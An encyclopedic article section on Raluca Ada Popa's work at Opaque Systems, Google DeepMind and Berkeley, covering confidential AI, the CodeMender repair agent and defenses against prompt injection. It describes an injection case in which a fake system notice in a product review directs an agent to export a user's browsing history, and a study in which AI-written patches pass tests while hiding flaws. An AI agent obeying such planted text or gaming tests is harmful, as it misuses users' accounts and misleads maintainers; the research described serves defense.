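In October 2023, Opaque Systems appointed Aaron Fulkerson, a former vice president of the software company ServiceNow, as chief executive. Poddar became chief technology officer. The company also opened early access to OpaquePrompts, which hides personal details from the provider of a language model by replacing them in the user's prompt. This was an early step from pooled databases toward AI. Popa's term as president ended in December 2024, and she joined Google DeepMind in 2025.

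By 2026 the company was selling "confidential AI", which runs AI models and agents inside enclaves so they can use sensitive data. In February, OPAQUE (2026) announced that it had raised $24 million at a valuation of about $300 million, bringing its total funding to $55.5 million. The venture capital firm Walden Catalyst led the round. Returning investors included Intel Capital, and Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body, invested for the first time.

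Three months later, Opaque bought cryptographic technology from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the applied research center of ATRC, one of Opaque's shareholders. In a company release carried by City AM, ATRC's secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, presented the sale as proof that the United Arab Emirates could produce "foundational technology that the world adopts". According to the release, this was the first time a US technology company had acquired cryptographic AI technology from the Emirates and deployed it at scale.

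According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the purchase gave Opaque a foothold in "sovereign AI", or AI that a country keeps under its own control. Opaque said it could supply cryptographic proof of where data was held, so national programs could use confidential AI without giving up jurisdiction over it. Its platform also produced evidence for audits under security standards and European law.

The claim about sovereignty goes too far. An attestation report by itself identifies a chip and the software on it but not where the chip is, so someone still has to vouch for its location. The signatures that make these reports credible come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are all American companies. A government in Abu Dhabi or Paris that relies on their enclaves may keep its data at home but still depends on foreign manufacturers to keep it secret.

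Opaque also developed TRACE, an open standard for producing verifiable evidence about AI agents while they run, with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and TII. They contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*). Such evidence could help a company show an auditor that an agent ran the approved software under the approved rules. It is less useful for showing that the agent behaved well, because an agent can run that software and still follow malicious instructions hidden in a document it reads.

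### The Anthropic deal

In October 2026, Opaque reached a deal with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In its February funding announcement, Opaque had named Anthropic among the companies that "adopted and endorsed" confidential AI.

Press reports describe the deal differently. Tătaru, drawing on Opaque's announcement, reported on October 14 that Anthropic had agreed to buy the company for an undisclosed sum. Five days later, Kovacs (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* that the purchase had taken place. On a Japanese security news site, 三村 (2026) reported in *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* that Anthropic was taking in Opaque's team while the company moved toward closing, and that Opaque's open-source work would continue.

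These accounts may describe the same transaction, since a buyer can take over a company's staff and technology and then shut down its business. Both are consistent with LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026), which reported that Anthropic would absorb the technology and the teams, and would use confidential computing to make the work of AI agents more secure. The difference matters most to Opaque's customers, who would need another supplier if the company closed. A closure would affect TRACE less, because the Linux Foundation already governs it. The price is undisclosed, so it is unclear whether investors received more or less than the $300 million valuation of eight months earlier.

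Tătaru names Popa as a co-founder but mentions no role for her in the deal. She had stopped being president almost two years earlier, and he reports that she works at Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main competitors.

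## Google DeepMind: securing AI systems and using AI to repair software

Biographies usually give 2025 as the year Popa joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A career profile on the recruitment site Stackforce gives November 2024, a month before her term as president of Opaque Systems ended. Parts of the profile are in the first person, so it probably reproduces her own account, and November 2024 is the more likely date. She coauthored *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google (2025) released in April 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.

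Her title varies by source. Stackforce lists her as a principal research scientist, while a 2026 conference biography lists her as a senior staff research scientist who leads the AGI security team. The most recent title, published in July 2026 in Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026), is Head of Security & Privacy Research and Gemini Security Lead. Gemini is Google's family of AI models. She is also still an associate professor at Berkeley, where she holds an endowed chair. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which she coauthored, listed her under Berkeley in November 2026. The Stackforce profile, from spring 2026, still had her on the board of Opaque Systems a few months before Anthropic's deal for the company.

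The Google job covers both attacks on AI and attacks that use it. A Google DeepMind job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Evaluations, Security and Privacy, DeepMind*, describes a team that looks for coming security problems in Gemini and in Google's AI agents, and works on them until the solutions are in the products. (An AI agent is a system in which a language model takes actions, such as clicking links or running programs.) Rodriguez, who leads research in the laboratory's Frontier & AGI Security Group, worked with colleagues to measure how much AI could help attackers. They examined more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks and identified seven typical sequences of steps. They looked for the steps that AI could make much cheaper, and wrote 50 challenges to test models on them.

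### How CodeMender repairs a flaw

Popa's most visible project at Google DeepMind is CodeMender, an agent that repairs security flaws in software. She and Four Flynn, the laboratory's vice president for security and privacy, announced it on October 6, 2025, in *Introducing CodeMender*.

CodeMender first looks for the cause of a flaw. It can search the source code and run the program in a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at each step. It also uses tools that security engineers already use. A fuzzer feeds the program huge numbers of odd inputs to find any that crash it. Static analysis examines the code without running it, while dynamic analysis examines its behavior as it runs. An SMT solver works out whether any input could satisfy a set of logical conditions, such as the conditions for a crash.

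A Gemini model then writes a patch, and CodeMender checks that the changed code compiles and passes its tests. The agent also compares the old and new versions on the same inputs. A separate tool built on a language model examines the differences for unintended changes in behavior. If a check fails, the agent revises the patch and tries again. When Popa and Flynn announced the system, researchers were reviewing every patch that passed these checks before submitting it to an open-source project.

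One of their examples began with a crash report for a heap buffer overflow, meaning that a program had gone past the end of a block of memory. The actual mistake was elsewhere, in how the program kept track of elements in XML, a text format that nests labeled items inside one another. Take this invented file:

`<order><item></item></order>`

A program reading it adds "order" to a list of open elements, then adds "item". It removes "item" at the first closing label and "order" at the second. Programmers call such a list a stack because the last element added is the first removed. If an unusual file makes the program skip a removal, the list no longer matches the file, and the program may later use a position in memory that does not exist.

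CodeMender used the debugger's output and a code search to trace the overflow back to the stack, and its final patch changed only a few lines. Adding a size check at the point of the crash would have stopped this particular crash but left the list wrong, so another file could have caused problems elsewhere.

CodeMender can also rewrite working code to make future mistakes less dangerous. The team applied it to parts of libwebp, Google's image compression library. Attackers had used an overflow in libwebp as part of an attack on iPhones that required no action by the owner. CodeMender added annotations giving the size of each block of memory, which the compiler can use to insert checks. If a block holds four values and a malicious image makes the program write a fifth, the check stops the program before it overwrites neighboring memory, which could let the attacker take control. Popa and Flynn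 wrote that this would have made the old flaw "unexploitable forever". That is a fair claim about taking over a phone, but an attacker could still make the program crash.

In its first six months, the team got 72 security fixes into open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Popa probably led or oversaw the work. She and Flynn signed the announcement, but neither is among the 13 people listed in its credits.

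### Bad patches and busy maintainers

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to understand a patch before they accept it, and an AI agent can write patches faster than anyone can read them. A bad patch can also be worse than none, because people stop looking for a flaw they believe is gone.

A 2026 study by researchers at the password-manager company 1Password supports the worry about quality. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complex flaws. They varied the instructions, the accuracy of the information they gave the models, and whether a model could test its work and try again. Few patches closed every known route of attack without making unwanted changes to the program's behavior. Some blocked one route and left others open. Others added a fragile check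 that passed the tests but did not remove the cause, the same mistake the hurried programmer made in the XML example. The researchers concluded that highly automated repair is currently more likely to do harm or hide a flaw than to fix one.

They did not test CodeMender or any Google model, and results from six unusually hard flaws are weak evidence about ordinary ones. CodeMender's designers clearly had these failures in mind, since the system looks for the root cause and checks for changes in behavior. But a bad patch that passes a test can also pass an automated judge, so human review is very important.

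Maintainers accepted 72 fixes, which suggests they found at least those patches worth having. Popa and Flynn did not report how many patches CodeMender had produced or how many the reviewers had rejected, so the accepted fixes don't show how often it is wrong. Google's own staff read the patches first, which answers much of the complaint about burdening maintainers, but only while Google keeps paying people to do that.

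### From research project to product

On July 21, 2026, Google offered CodeMender to its cloud customers as a preview. In *Now in preview*, Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) explained that it scans a customer's code for flaws, then tries to prove each one by writing an attack and running it in an isolated environment. If the attack works, CodeMender writes and tests a patch and shows a developer which lines it would change. Running the attack first saves developers from studying false alarms. The customer's developers now do the final review and must approve each patch before it enters the code.

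On the same day, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) announced a small model trained to find, confirm and patch flaws. Because the model is cheap to run, CodeMender can call it several times on the same code, explore more of the program's possible behavior, and combine the findings in one report. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 distinct confirmed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, compared with 47 for the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of the 55 were flaws that neither of the other models found.

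The specialized training therefore made the model moderately but usefully better than the ordinary version. The lead over Claude is harder to interpret because Anthropic had released newer models by then. Popa and Flynn noted that in another of their tests, later versions of competing models refused to do the work.

Google was already using the new model on Chrome, Android, YouTube and its other products, but it limited outside access to governments and trusted partners. Everyone else, including Cloud customers, got CodeMender with Google's ordinary Gemini models. In October, Google likewise gave vetted defenders access first to a newer model, which scored 88.2% on the security benchmark SEC-bench Pro, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*.

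### Prompt injection

CodeMender uses AI to protect ordinary software, while Popa's group at Berkeley has been working on protecting AI agents themselves. A central threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system will follow them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the reviews of a product. One review contains a fake system notice stating that the user has authorized the agent to open the settings page and export their browsing history. The language model receives both the user's request and the review as text, and it may follow the notice instead of the request. Because the agent is logged in as the user, the attacker can then use the user's account without learning the password.

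*GoEX* (2024), an early project by Popa and her Berkeley colleagues, dealt with the consequences of an agent's bad actions, whatever their cause. At the time, people usually checked a language model's output before it took effect. The researchers expected agents to act too often for people to check each action first, so they proposed letting people check afterward. Their software had an undo function and limited the damage an agent could do. For example, a user could restore a calendar entry that an agent had deleted by mistake, and an agent with access to only one folder could not damage the rest. Undoing is little help against theft, however, because nobody can recall a private file once an agent has sent it to an attacker.

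### Baya: writing the program first

The group's work in 2026 aims to stop the hijacking itself. Most web agents run in a loop called ReAct, in which the model looks at a page, chooses an action, carries it out and looks again. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Popa coauthored, called this "the wrong default for web agents". In a ReAct loop, the model reads the attacker's text while deciding what to do next.

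Chow and colleagues then built an agent, Baya, that makes its decisions before it sees the website. If a user asks for the highest-rated noise-canceling headphones under $200, a language model turns the request into a Python program. A simplified, invented version might look like this:

```
results = shop.search("noise-canceling headphones")
affordable = [p for p in results if p.price < 200]
best = max(affordable, key=lambda p: p.rating)
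shop.add_to_cart(best)
```

Baya runs the program on the live site only after that. A product description may contain an instruction to open the settings page, but the program handles the description only as data, and none of its four lines opens any settings. Popa's earlier system Opaque planned queries on the customer's computer for much the same reason, so that the untrusted side could not choose the steps.

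Some tasks, such as summarizing reviews, require a model to read the page. The program can pass the text to a separate model that cannot act on the site. A malicious review might still distort the summary, but it could not make the agent buy something. When a program fails, the first model has to repair it. An error message could carry the attacker's text back to that model, so Baya gives the model only restricted information about the error.

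The hard part is telling the model in advance what a website can do. Baya needs a complete list of operations before it starts, whereas an ordinary agent discovers the buttons as it goes. Chow and colleagues made these lists by hand for each test site, starting from the site's own programming interface and writing browser scripts for whatever it lacked. They also had to add rules that the official documentation omitted. For example, the test shop's documentation described product options as optional, but adding clothes to the cart failed unless the program chose a size and color.

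They tested Baya on 581 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of working copies of sites such as a shop and the code-hosting service GitLab. They tested its security with WASP, a set of prompt injection attacks on web agents. They compared Baya with two ReAct agents, one of which could also use the websites' programming interfaces.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Time in seconds |
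|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 |
| ReAct with browser and programming interface | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 |
| ReAct with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 |

About half of Baya's 22.7-point advantage over the browser-only agent seems to come from having a programming interface, because the ReAct agent with one gained 11.6 points. About one in six attacks on that agent still succeeded, so a better interface does not make the loop safe. Baya's main drawback is its speed. It took nearly four times as long as the faster of the two options with an interface, and more than five times as long as the browser-only agent.

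An earlier secure agent, which hides untrusted content from the model, also stopped every attack. GitLab was the only site where the researchers ran both agents. The earlier agent completed 75.3% of tasks there, and Baya's completion rate was 17.6 percentage points higher.

The 0% figure covers only hijacking. A dishonest seller might still trick Baya into buying a counterfeit, because the purchase was already part of the plan. Baya also has to trust the website's owner. It cannot handle some requests that people make of their assistants, such as "find the email from my boss and do what it asks", because the steps are in the email. Piet and colleagues found no tasks of that kind in WebArena, and judged that 81% of its tasks needed no language model once the program was running. Baya's completion rate therefore comes from a benchmark that does not include such requests.

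In May 2025, Popa's employer, Google DeepMind (2025), recommended a broader, layered defense that combines training models to resist injections, checking their inputs and outputs, and adding safeguards to the system around them. Piet and colleagues called training and monitoring valuable but wrote that such methods work "without addressing the core architectural flaw". Piet and colleagues have the stronger argument for tasks that an agent can plan in advance, because Baya's protection against hijacking does not depend on a model recognizing an attack, but an assistant that has to take instructions from email still needs the layered defense.

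### Other work on language models

The darkmatter newsletter's *TL;DR #14* describes three more of the group's 2026 papers. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* found that outsiders can expose the reasoning that AI companies try to hide from users. *GradShield* removes examples from a model's additional training data if they would weaken its safety training, even when they look harmless.

*Opal* applies Opaque's oblivious approach to AI assistants that keep a long memory of someone's emails and meetings. This memory needs more storage than an enclave can easily provide, so most of it has to be encrypted and stored on an ordinary disk. *Opal* keeps the reasoning and an index inside the enclave and makes the disk accesses oblivious, which makes the system somewhat slower.

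### What Popa has said about AI security

Popa has made most of her public statements on AI security jointly with others. The two posts with Flynn also promote Google's products, so they do not purely express her personal views.

In October 2025, the two wrote that as AI found more flaws, it would become "increasingly difficult for humans alone to keep up". They described their approach to CodeMender as cautious and hoped eventually to release it to all software developers. In the May 2026 position paper, Popa and her Berkeley coauthors called ReAct "insecure by design" for web agents. They wrote that the main barrier to their alternative was that most websites lack a suitable interface for programs. They called closing that gap "an infrastructure problem, not a modeling problem".

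The program for ACM's CAIS 2026 conference listed a May 29 talk by Popa titled *Securing Gemini from Cyberattack Misuse*.

In July 2026, Popa and Flynn warned that AI agents were becoming able to find flaws "faster than defenders can fix them". They justified the limits on Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber by citing its "dual-use nature", and said that early access would give "frontline defenders a head start". They reported that in two hours, the model found flaws in Google's public programming interfaces that would let an attacker run programs on the company's systems. It also found a memory flaw in a sensitive service, and wrote an attack that got past two standard defenses and worked every time.

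A model that can do this is dangerous in the wrong hands, so restricting it was reasonable. But the restriction gives defenders a head start only until attackers get a comparable model from someone else. Governments and large partners also get access first, while many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software have to wait.
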